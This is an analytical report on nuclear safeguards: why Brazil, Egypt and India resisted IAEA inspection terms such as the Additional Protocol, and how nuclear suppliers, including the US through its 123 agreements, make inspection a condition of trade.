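The protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. The IAEA cannot routinely check every declaration, and it generally needs a question or inconsistency to resolve before it can send inspectors to places outside nuclear sites.

The IAEA draws a weaker conclusion each year about states without an Additional Protocol. For 2024, 31 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol, and the IAEA concluded that their declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use (Energy Jobline, 2025). The IAEA made no finding about whether those states had anything undeclared.

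### Who has accepted it

In June 2026 Japan told the IAEA's Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, two more than the IAEA had counted a year earlier. The IAEA had also counted protocols in the five nuclear-weapon states and India, which do not have comprehensive agreements.

In mid-2025 another 47 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind but no protocol in force. Many are small countries with little to inspect. Those with larger nuclear programmes or ambitions include Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iran, along with Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. Algeria signed a protocol in February 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

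### Brazil's argument

Brazil (2026) told the NPT Review Conference on 5 May that Article III of the treaty requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Brazil has. It said that protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments", so nobody may make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. This is largely correct as law, and the parties agreed in 2010 that each state decides for itself whether to conclude a protocol. However, the right to refuse a protocol doesn't explain why Brazil refuses.

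Brazil's political reason for refusing is that non-proliferation cannot be separated from the nuclear-weapon states' duty to disarm, as it argued in the same statement. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to an earlier conference, explains this position more fully. Brazil's Congress approved joining the NPT in 1998 on the understanding that effective measures would follow to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons. In December 2008 the government adopted a defence strategy under which Brazil would accept safeguards commitments beyond the NPT only after the nuclear-weapon states had advanced towards disarmament.

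Brazil argues that states which have already given up nuclear weapons shouldn't keep taking on new duties while the states that have them put off their own. Inspecting Brazil more closely would not delay American or Russian disarmament, so critics can fairly ask what refusing achieves. But after the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995, non-nuclear-weapon states had few other things left to withhold as leverage. Brazil also does not say how much disarmament it would require before it accepts the Protocol, which leaves the decision entirely to Brazil.

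Brazil also argues that it is already well inspected. In 2015 it reported having 25 nuclear facilities under safeguards and about 60 inspections a year. The facilities included an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant at military sites. In May 2026 it cited the IAEA's consistent conclusion that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. This is evidence that Brazil has complied with its existing agreement, but it doesn't address the case for the protocol, which concerns material and work that a government might not declare.

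### Inspection between neighbours

Many of those 60 inspections involve the joint agency, ABACC. In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and both were under military rule for much of that time. Each secretly developed enrichment technology, and both refused to join the NPT. After civilian governments returned, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in July 1991 the countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes.

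The same agreement created ABACC and a common system of accounts for all nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. In December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which also put all of that material under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. It took effect in March 1994, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Brazil*. ABACC and the IAEA make their own measurements but co-ordinate their visits.

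Brazil therefore accepted full IAEA inspection four years before it joined the NPT, a treaty it regarded as discriminatory. This is some evidence that reciprocity made inspection easier to accept, because the terms were the same for Brazil and its main rival. It isn't conclusive, because both countries also wanted foreign technology and better relations with the United States, and their new civilian leaders wanted control over programmes that the armed forces had run in secret.

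The arrangement has a practical advantage over inspection by a distant body, because Argentina has a direct interest in knowing whether Brazil is building a bomb and its engineers know the technology. But two neighbours on good terms may become less suspicious of each other than other countries would like, so the IAEA still has to reach its own conclusions. The Quadripartite Agreement also follows the IAEA's standard model, so it lacks the protocol's wider declarations and complementary access. ABACC could provide a reciprocal version of the protocol only if Brazil and Argentina agreed to give it similar powers. The main group of nuclear exporters accepts their existing arrangement as a temporary substitute for the protocol in sales of the most sensitive technology.

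### Fuel for submarines

Brazil also has reason to care about the scope of inspections because its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. The NPT bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives but not from putting reactors in warships. A navy will not want inspectors on board, and the fuel may stay at sea for years, so the IAEA needs some way to confirm that the uranium has not gone into a weapon.

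Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT permits, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement differs somewhat in providing for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use for propulsion. Brazil says it has consulted the IAEA and ABACC regularly since 2022 on procedures that would let the IAEA rule out diversion without learning the navy's secrets. Senior officials of both agencies have visited the relevant facilities.

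Australia is dealing with a similar problem under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that under the plan announced in March 2023, the United States would deliver three submarines in the early 2030s. Australia would later operate a new class designed with Britain.

| | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Low-enriched uranium from its own industry | Weapons-grade uranium, supplied inside sealed reactors |
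| Clause that applies | Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement | Article 14 of its comprehensive agreement |
| Enrichment plants | Yes | No |
| Additional Protocol | None | In force since December 1997 |

Australia's fuel is more dangerous because, once removed from the reactor, it could be used in a bomb after chemical processing, without further enrichment. Brazil would have to enrich its fuel much more, but it has the expertise and the plants to do so. The protocol matters more in a country with those skills, because diverted submarine fuel would have to be processed in secret, and the protocol gives inspectors more ways to find a hidden plant. Without it, the IAEA would have less assurance that Brazil had no such plants, just as some of the country's declared uranium moved beyond ordinary inspection.

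Other governments have objected strongly to Australia's plan. China argued that the current system cannot safeguard the reactors effectively, and that the IAEA's member states should agree on the rules by consensus instead of leaving its staff to negotiate them. Russia accepted that the plan did not violate Australia's safeguards agreement but said it would set a precedent. Egypt warned that transferring weapons-grade material without safeguards threatens the non-proliferation regime. Australia replied that it would work openly with the IAEA to meet the highest non-proliferation standard.

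Brazil has to be more careful, because strict rules written for Australia could also constrain Brazil's navy. In May 2026 it argued against a "one-size-fits-all approach" to naval propulsion and stressed that its submarine would carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched fuel.

### Egypt's argument

Egypt's deputy foreign minister, Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy, said in Cairo that Egypt would not sign the protocol because it was voluntary and because Israel had not joined the NPT. Egypt "will not accept any additional commitment", he said, according to the AP report *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*. He also complained that nuclear fuel exporters were demanding promises not to enrich uranium, although the NPT allows enrichment.

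Egypt's position goes back to the 1995 bargain over extending the NPT. Its working paper for the treaty's parties, *Implementation of the 1995 resolution and the 2000 and 2010 outcomes* (2012), argues that the extension was possible only as part of a package that included a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and put its nuclear facilities under full safeguards. By 2012, Israel was the only state in the region that had done neither. On this account, Egypt gave up its chance to limit the treaty's duration and did not receive what it was promised in return.

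Diplomacy since then has not changed Israel's position. The parties agreed in 2010 to hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but the organisers postponed it without setting a new date. A separate series of UN meetings began in 2019. In a more recent statement, Egypt says that every state in the region except Israel took part in the first five sessions, and that Israel's refusal to join the NPT perpetuates a "dangerous imbalance".

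Brazil objects that the NPT itself is unequal, because it puts the five nuclear-weapon states in a separate class. Egypt objects instead that the treaty doesn't bind its neighbour Israel, and that Egypt has become more transparent while Israel has not. If Israel joined, it would have to do so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, with the same duties as Egypt.

The two countries' objections would also need different remedies. If the United States and Russia made deep cuts in their arsenals, Brazil might consider its condition met, but Egypt would still face an uninspected reactor at Dimona. Israel could largely remove Egypt's stated objection by accepting full safeguards, but Brazil's would remain. Egypt also criticises the nuclear-weapon states, and in 2024 accused them of "procrastination" over disarmament, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt*. However, Ramzy gave a different reason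 for refusing the protocol.

### Egypt's undeclared experiments

Egypt's case for refusing closer inspection became harder to make in February 2005, when the IAEA disclosed that it was investigating Egypt's nuclear research. Scientists at the Inshas research centre near Cairo had experimented with small amounts of uranium and thorium, in some cases irradiating samples in research reactors. Egypt's safeguards agreement required it to report this work, but it had not done so, and it had also failed to declare some nuclear material.

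The IAEA's director general called the failures a matter of concern, but the inspectors found no sign that Egypt had extracted plutonium. AP reported that the research went back as far as four decades, was not aimed at weapons and did not include enrichment. Egypt had not kept the work entirely secret, since papers its nuclear scientists had published helped to start the inquiry.

The episode partly supports the case for the protocol, because Egypt's existing declarations were incomplete and the protocol would have required more information about fuel-cycle research and the buildings at Inshas. But it is weak evidence that Egypt refuses the protocol in order to hide a weapons programme. The experiments were small, Egypt co-operated with the investigation, and the IAEA resolved much of the matter with the powers it already had.

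### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Secrecy is a more plausible alternative explanation for Brazil's refusal than for Egypt's. Under the protocol, Brazil would have to declare workshops that make centrifuge parts and research that involves no nuclear material. The IAEA could then ask to visit those sites. The dispute at Resende was about centrifuges in one hall, but the protocol would also cover the places where Brazil designs and builds them. In its 2015 report, Brazil follows its paragraph on disarmament with one defending the right to protect commercial information about enrichment.

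Managed access would let Brazil shield commercial secrets from inspectors, so protecting its centrifuge technology is a weaker explanation for its refusal, though still a possible one. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands also have centrifuge secrets, and they have accepted the protocol. However, the IAEA already knew their companies' technology well, so Brazil may have had more to lose.

Naval interests may also help explain Brazil's refusal. The 2008 defence strategy that set the disarmament condition also made a nuclear-powered submarine a national priority. The navy designed the centrifuges, so it would be among the organisations most affected by wider declarations. It therefore had good reason to welcome the condition, though this does not prove that naval officers wrote it to protect their programme.

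Brazil's changing position is evidence of bargaining. In May 2004 its ambassador to the United States, Roberto Abdenur, said that Brazil had never refused to sign the protocol and was reviewing it carefully. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* reports that he wanted recognition of Brazil's "special situation" as a country that had ended its own weapons programme. Brazil would have had little reason to review the protocol if it had always made disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states an absolute condition for signing. By 2008 that condition was official policy. Brazil may have concluded that signing would bring it little, or that refusal had become useful in talks about its submarine.

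The disarmament grievance is still probably sincere. Brazil's Congress tied NPT membership to disarmament in 1998, years before the dispute at Resende. While Brazil was still considering the protocol, Abdenur pressed the same point by criticising an American policy document for stressing the continued usefulness of nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's Ambassador Discusses Nonproliferation* (2004). At the same event, the Brazil specialist Luis Bitencourt described resentment that inspections had again raised doubts about a country that had ended its secret programme and joined the NPT. The grievance and the wish to protect naval technology lead to the same policy, so Brazil has never had to choose between them.

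Egypt's stated reason for refusing is hard to separate from bargaining, because Egypt openly withholds commitments in order to put pressure on Israel and its allies. It does the same with other arms treaties. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, Egypt has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it has signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear test ban and the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

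Egypt has also stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is the most useful comparison because it has no inspectors. The cost of inspections and the fear of exposing secrets therefore cannot explain Egypt's absence. Egypt's policy of linking its own commitments to Israel's can explain it, although Egypt might also want to keep some military options open. The policy has failed so far as a bargaining tactic, since Israel has not joined the NPT or opened Dimona to inspection.

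Cost is the weakest explanation for either country's refusal. Neither Brazil nor Egypt has made expense a main argument. Brazil would need staff and money to collect information from universities and manufacturers as well as nuclear plants, but Canada and Japan do this with larger nuclear industries, and many poorer countries with few officials have also joined the protocol.

### The supporters' reply

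The protocol's supporters argue that it has become the normal way to verify compliance with the NPT, even though the treaty doesn't require it. In June 2026 the EU called the combination of a comprehensive agreement and a protocol the "current verification standard". Brazil rejects that description because a voluntary measure that everyone calls standard can become compulsory in practice. A state that declines it may then have to explain why, or lose trade with suppliers that insist on it.

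Supporters can also point to states that share the grievances but accepted the protocol. Jordan, Kuwait, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates all have protocols in force, although Israel's exemption affects them as much as it affects Egypt. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand have campaigned for nuclear disarmament at least as hard as Brazil, and they have protocols too. Indonesia resisted an unconditional extension of the NPT in 1995 but brought its protocol into force in 1999.

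These cases show that resentment of unequal treatment is not enough by itself to make a state refuse, though Brazil and Egypt may still be sincere in objecting to it. Some governments joined under pressure or in return for technology, and few had as much to protect or to bargain with as Brazil and Egypt. Austria, unlike Brazil, has no centrifuges, and Jordan has never had Egypt's influence over Arab policy on the NPT.

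South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons, is the hardest case for Brazil to answer. It too enriched uranium in secret, and it regularly criticises the nuclear-weapon states for failing to disarm, but it has had a protocol since 2002. Hiroshima for Peace reports that South Africa still calls the protocol voluntary, as Brazil does, but wants every state to adopt it.

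## How did India refuse the NPT and obtain its own inspection terms?

While Brazil and Egypt joined the NPT and refused only the Additional Protocol, India refused the treaty itself. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and tested five more in 1998. For 34 years most exporters would not sell it reactors or fuel. They changed their rules for India in 2008, after it agreed to let the IAEA inspect some of its reactors but not others.

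### The argument from principle

India initially supported the idea of a non-proliferation treaty. In March 1967 the government told the Parliament of India (1967) that it favoured an early agreement and would judge any draft by a 1965 UN resolution, which asked for balanced obligations between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

That year V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee negotiating the treaty in Geneva, explained what this would involve. He argued that nuclear weapons would keep spreading unless all countries stopped producing material for them. He denied that India was asking for this as compensation for signing. The NPT fell well short of his standard because it did not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from producing more of this material.

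Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, made the best-known version of the argument after the 1998 tests. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argued that because every country's security interests are equally legitimate, either all states should give up nuclear weapons or any state may rely on them. He asked why deterrence would work for Western countries but not for India. He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made matters worse, because a division that was due for review after 25 years became permanent.

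Singh objected to the division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and unequal inspection was one consequence of it. The usual reply is that each additional nuclear-armed state raises the risk of war or accident, however responsible its government is. That is a reason for India not to build a bomb, but it doesn't explain why the other five should keep theirs.

### The security interest

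India also had a more immediate reason to refuse. China attacked it in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, and India fought Pakistan in 1965. Singh says Indian leaders sought international guarantees of protection and didn't get them. By the 1990s India also faced a Pakistani nuclear programme that, he says, China had helped to build. Joining the NPT would have barred India from building nuclear weapons while allowing China to keep its own.

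Both arguments supported refusing the NPT, but the two objections had different remedies. A treaty with equal duties would have met the objection from principle, while resolving the security concern would have required a reliable guarantee against China or Chinese disarmament.

Secret papers from 1968 suggest that security mattered more. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study of those papers by an Indian defence institute, concludes that India had decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers presented their joint draft in March. It finds that the decision rested on national interest, including the wish to keep a nuclear option open, although India presented it as an idealistic cause. Officials told India's UN delegation to vote for amendments that linked the treaty more closely to disarmament, according to instructions now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The officials thought it "safe to predict"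 that the amendments wouldn't go far enough, so the delegates could still give that as the reason for not signing. Modest improvements to the text would therefore not have changed India's position.

But India's belief in the principle of equal terms was also sincere. It called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, ten years before the Chinese bomb, and it later accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules bind every party equally. Equal terms were not enough by themselves, though. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also binds its parties equally, but India took no part in the negotiations and has not signed it. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined either, so signing would have disarmed India but not China.

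### What India and the United States agreed

The settlement began with a joint statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh on 18 July 2005. Bush promised to seek changes in American law and in the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members co-ordinate their export controls. The group normally required comprehensive safeguards in countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. India was no longer asking for the privileged class of nuclear states to be abolished. According to *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), by India's Ministry of External Affairs, India offered to accept the same responsibilities as the United States and other leading nuclear countries, and expected the same benefits.

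India promised to separate its civil and military facilities, put the civil ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It also promised not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. Bush had proposed a similar restriction in 2004, which a Brazilian diplomat had called unacceptable.

The separation plan followed in March 2006. India would offer 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, the ordinary kind, for safeguards by 2014, counting both those in operation and those under construction. This would raise the share of thermal capacity under inspection from 19 to 65 percent. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards, and two were imported Russian reactors still under construction at Kudankulam. The main addition was eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each.

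The government alone decided what counted as civil. It could leave a facility off the list because inspections might harm national security, or merely because the facility belonged to a larger strategic complex. It excluded eight thermal reactors and both of its fast breeders, which can make more plutonium than they consume. The civil list also included a mathematics institute and a cancer centre, which the plan itself described as irrelevant to safeguards.

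India justified this freedom by explaining that its weapons programme had grown out of civil research, so the two shared sites and staff. This overlap made them difficult to separate, but it also gave other governments a reason to want more inspection.

The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with Brazil among the participants, adopted an American draft exemption for India by consensus (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). The exemption lets members sell India nuclear material and equipment for safeguarded civil facilities. The decision is based on India's commitments, including its moratorium on nuclear tests (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). If a member believes that circumstances have changed, the group must meet to discuss it, but a new test would not end trade automatically.

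The US Congress approved the bilateral trade agreement soon afterwards.

### India's safeguards agreement

India's agreement follows the IAEA's older system, which applies safeguards to particular items instead of a whole country. The table compares India's terms with those for the NPT's two classes of states.

| | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear-weapon state | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the facilities? | Nobody, because safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear material | The government lists facilities and the IAEA selects some of them | The government lists facilities, and all of them come under safeguards |
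| Can the government withdraw a working facility? | No, unless it leaves the NPT | Yes, for national security | No, unless the IAEA agrees |
| What about nuclear weapons? | The treaty forbids them | The programme is outside inspection | The programme is outside inspection |
| What does its Additional Protocol add? | If it has one, wide reporting and access | Less, and it varies by country | Mainly reports on certain exports |

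Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India chooses which facilities to submit to safeguards "on the basis of its sole determination" and notifies the agency. Safeguards apply from the day the agency receives the notice. They end only if India and the IAEA jointly decide that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work, or agree to end the whole agreement. Safeguards also cover imported fuel, and any plutonium made from it, if the supply contract requires them. If India moves such material to a facility it has not submitted, inspectors can follow it there.

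For the facilities on its list, India's promise is therefore firmer than those of the five nuclear-weapon states. It is arguably firmer even than that of an ordinary NPT member, which can leave the treaty on three months' notice. India's advantage is that it decides which facilities to put on the list.

### "Corrective measures"

India worried that it might accept permanent inspections and then lose its foreign fuel. This had partly happened in late 2004, when Russia declined to supply more uranium for two safeguarded reactors at Tarapur because of the suppliers' guidelines. The separation plan therefore promised safeguards "in perpetuity" on the understanding that India would have secure fuel supplies and could take "corrective measures" if those supplies failed.

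The final agreement mentions these measures once, in its preamble, and does not define them. The broadest reading would let India take its reactors out of safeguards if its fuel supply were cut off. A milder reading would let it use stockpiled fuel, find another supplier or switch to Indian uranium, but spent fuel already under safeguards would stay under them. Critics of the deal abroad feared the first reading, while some critics in India feared that the phrase meant nothing. Chellaney (2008), in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, called the phrase cosmetic and argued that India's obligations would be irrevocable.

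Chellaney's reading fits the text better. A preamble can help to interpret a treaty but doesn't normally create a right that contradicts its articles, and the articles let India end safeguards only with the IAEA's consent. But the agreement preserves India's other rights under international law, so if its fuel supply were cut off, Indian lawyers could still argue that the basis for the agreement no longer existed. The vague wording probably helped both sides, because the Indian government could tell its parliament that it had protected the fuel supply, and supplier governments could tell their own legislatures that the safeguards were permanent.

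### A protocol with little in it

India had also promised an Additional Protocol for its civil facilities. The protocol entered into force on 25 July 2014, according to the IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014). Eurasia Review's *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* defends the ratification as completing India's side of the bargain. That is fair in formal terms, since India had carried out the separation plan roughly on schedule.

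India's additional protocol requires less than the standard version, which has 30 specific reporting obligations. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) found that India seemed to have accepted one new duty, which was to report exports to non-nuclear-weapon states above 10 tons of uranium or 20 tons of thorium a year. India's version also omits complementary access, so inspectors can't use it to look for undeclared work.

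In a leaked 2009 cable, the American ambassador to the IAEA reported that the draft was weaker even than the Russian and Chinese protocols. He wrote that some IAEA officials saw it as a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

### Did the extra inspections achieve anything?

Supporters of the deal could point to eight more reactors under permanent inspection. But the Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, noted that the plan offered less assurance than comprehensive safeguards, and that the type of facility matters as well as the number.

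The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that the eight excluded thermal reactors could produce about 1,250 kg of reactor-grade plutonium a year. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kg for a possible bomb, that is enough for more than 150 bombs. A new breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which India has not put under safeguards, could add as much as 140 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. It began its first chain reaction in April 2026, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Nuclear Power Plants in India*. India would still have to extract the plutonium and choose to use it in weapons, but in 2006 the head of its Atomic Energy Commission said that the country's strategic need for plutonium required additional power reactors.

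Inspectors at the listed reactors therefore can't limit the size of India's arsenal, just as inspectors at an American fuel plant can't limit the American one. They can check that foreign fuel doesn't go into weapons, which is still useful to the countries that sell it.

Experts disagree about how well the agreement keeps safeguarded items from contributing to unsafeguarded production. Robertson and Carlson's paper, *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, identifies civil plants that inspectors don't visit as a third category, between the safeguarded civil plants and the military ones. It argues that some provisions let India use safeguarded items to help produce unsafeguarded material. An Indian study, *Critical Analysis of India's Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754*, maintains that the negotiators drafted the text to prevent this.

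Part of the difficulty is that safeguarded and unsafeguarded material can share a plant. If India processes spent fuel of both kinds together, inspectors monitor the whole batch, and India and the IAEA then agree which part of the output stays under safeguards. The accounts can balance even when the same equipment and staff serve both programmes.

### The reaction of Pakistan and NPT members

Pakistan warned in July 2008 that the deal could fuel a nuclear arms race in South Asia, and it wanted similar access to nuclear trade. From 2009 it blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons. It argued, among other things, that importing uranium for civil reactors would let India keep its own limited supply for military use.

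The record partly supports Pakistan's argument. Indian reactors ran below capacity in 2008–10 because uranium was short, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. By July 2017, 14 safeguarded reactors were running on imported uranium, and the eight uninspected reactors were close to full power on Indian uranium. Imports had evidently eased the shortage for those eight. This doesn't show that India made more bombs, because the uninspected reactors also generate electricity.

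Six supplier governments openly opposed the exemption before giving way. The peace organisation WILPF blamed their reversal on strong US pressure. It also claimed that the exemption violated the NPT, which is doubtful because Article III(2) requires safeguards on what a country exports, and India accepted those. The suppliers' own guidelines made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. NPT members had endorsed that condition at their 1995 conference, so the suppliers broke a political commitment by exempting India.

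Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association predicted lasting damage, calling the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" (Kimball 2008). Japanese campaign groups said it risked shaking the NPT's foundations (Nuke Info Tokyo, *Japanese Groups Protest NSG Exemption for India*). The non-aligned group's 2025 demand for stricter export conditions on states outside the treaty suggests that the resentment lasted. But no state has left the NPT to seek India's terms. Brazil made its refusal of the Additional Protocol official policy three months after the exemption, but the timing is weak evidence of a link, because Brazil had joined the consensus for the exemption and gave disarmament as its reason for refusing the protocol.

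### Did holding out pay?

Some Indians agreed with the critics that India had won better terms than the NPT's members, and were pleased about it. Chari (2006) wrote in *Parsing the Separation Plan* that India had gained recognition as a "quasi nuclear weapon state" and would get nuclear technology without joining the treaty or opening its whole programme to inspectors. A country that signed the NPT in 1968 had to give up weapons and accept inspectors everywhere in return for the same trade.

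The wait set back India's nuclear power program. India had to develop most of its reactors and fuel plants alone. Until the mid-1990s, its power reactors had some of the lowest capacity factors in the world, meaning that they produced far less electricity than they could have. The World Nuclear Association attributes this to the technical difficulties of isolation. As late as 2023, nuclear power supplied only about 2 percent of India's electricity, in substantial part because of that isolation.

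The rewards since 2008 have also been smaller than promised, and the main commercial gain so far has been uranium. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the exemption as the end of India's isolation from the nuclear mainstream. In 2009 the state nuclear company was aiming for 60 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. By August 2026 India had 8.78 gigawatts, according to Telangana Today's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). Every power reactor India has started building since the exemption is of Indian or Russian design. Western companies stayed away largely because a 2010 law, which India replaced only in December 2025, could make suppliers pay for accidents.

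Whether India benefited from refusing therefore depends mostly on the value of the bomb. If India had wanted only electricity, joining in 1968 would almost certainly have been better. But the treaty was never acceptable to a government convinced that it needed nuclear weapons against China, and the 2008 settlement removed much of the disadvantage of staying out.

It is also doubtful that India got its terms because it refused. Pakistan and Israel refused too, and the suppliers gave neither of them an exemption. India had a huge potential market and a good record of not spreading nuclear technology, and Washington wanted it as a partner in Asia. A small state that copied India's refusal would have had none of these advantages.

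## How do suppliers make inspection the price of strategic technology?

The rule that nuclear exporters waived for India in 2008 was a condition of sale. A government that controls a technology can refuse to sell it unless the buyer accepts checks, and the seller need not accept the same checks in return. The buyer consents, but if nobody else sells the technology, it must otherwise go without. Exporters have imposed such conditions on nuclear trade since before the NPT, and the United States now imposes similar conditions on the chips that train and run AI systems.

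### From one plant to the whole country

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil two power reactors, with six more planned, and plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. India had exploded its first nuclear device the year before, and the United States objected strongly. Squassoni and Fite report that Washington couldn't prevent the sale but persuaded West Germany to require safeguards on the technology it transferred. Brazil, then outside the NPT, accepted inspectors where it used German technology, while its armed forces secretly worked on enrichment elsewhere.

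Conditions on a single sale cover only the goods sold, which can leave the buyer's other nuclear work uninspected. Congress closed this gap for American exports in 1978 by requiring buyers without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on the same condition in 1992, though Squassoni and Fite date it from 1995, when the NPT's members endorsed it. To buy even one foreign reactor, a country without nuclear weapons now had to open its whole nuclear programme to inspection. The NPT already required this of its non-nuclear-weapon states, so the condition put pressure on the few countries outside the treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states could go on buying without it.

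Exporters argued for longer about enrichment and reprocessing. In 2004, President Bush proposed limiting sales of this technology to countries that already had working plants. Critics said this would create a third class of states, without nuclear weapons but "trusted" with sensitive technology. Argentine officials said they would not let such a restriction go forward. This was a serious threat because Argentina belongs to the Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus.

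The group settled on different terms in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), members should sell this technology only to a buyer with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until it has a protocol, a buyer can qualify through other safeguards arrangements with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the IAEA's Board has approved. ABACC fits that description, so Brazil and Argentina stayed eligible without the protocol. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they discourage such sales to anyone. Brazil and Argentina probably got this wording because, unlike most buyers, they had a vote on it.

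### The Emirati and Saudi terms

The United States adds its own conditions through "123 agreements", named after the governing section of American law. It has negotiated them with 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA, according to National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The partner must keep what it buys under safeguards permanently and get American consent before it re-exports, enriches or reprocesses any of it. If a non-nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its goods back. The law also requires non-nuclear-weapon states, but not nuclear-weapon states such as China, to have safeguards on all their nuclear material.

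The law's conditions do not include an Additional Protocol, but since 2020 a president who wants a new agreement without one has had to justify the omission to Congress.

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms, which American politicians call the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia signed a much looser agreement in July 2026. The table compares the two agreements, using the Arms Control Association's reading of the Saudi text and The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal*.

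| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Gives it up | Possible up to 5 percent after a two-year joint study and written agreement, and up to 20 percent after a further study |
| Reprocessing | Gives it up | Not ruled out |
| Inspection beyond the comprehensive agreement | Additional Protocol, covering the whole country | A special safeguards agreement, covering only sites of American-Saudi co-operation |

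At those sites, the special agreement has the same rules as the protocol on describing buildings, short-notice visits and environmental samples, and it requires the same kind of ten-year plan. The IAEA's Board must approve the arrangement before any joint nuclear work begins.

The difference would matter if inspectors found uranium particles at a joint plant that didn't match anything Saudi Arabia had declared, and suspected they came from a workshop in another city. The protocol would let inspectors ask for access to the workshop. Under the Saudi terms, the two governments only promise to consult the IAEA immediately about how to resolve the question. The agency could still conduct a special inspection, but only with Saudi consent.

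Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies criticized the US-Saudi nuclear deal as "a revolutionary new approach" to non-proliferation (Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026)). He said the United States was at least theoretically willing to transfer highly sensitive technology without asking for the best safeguards available. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

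Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, once proposed a Senate bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol and give up enrichment. In July he defended the new terms by pointing to competition, saying "We're not the only show in town", according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, and has invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors.

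This argument is strong for reactors but weaker for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already co-operate with it on nuclear energy. As members of the Suppliers Group, both should follow its 2011 rule. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so it would earn less from a customer that makes its own. The United States may therefore have given up more than its rivals were offering.

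A better argument for the deal is that the NPT lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium under ordinary safeguards, with no American involvement. If that was the alternative, a joint plant with extra inspections is an improvement. The deal may also delay a Saudi plant. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study doesn't support enrichment, Saudi Arabia must wait ten years before pursuing it at home or with another partner. But the extra inspections might not apply to a plant built after that wait. Two side letters, which probably contain the details, remain secret.

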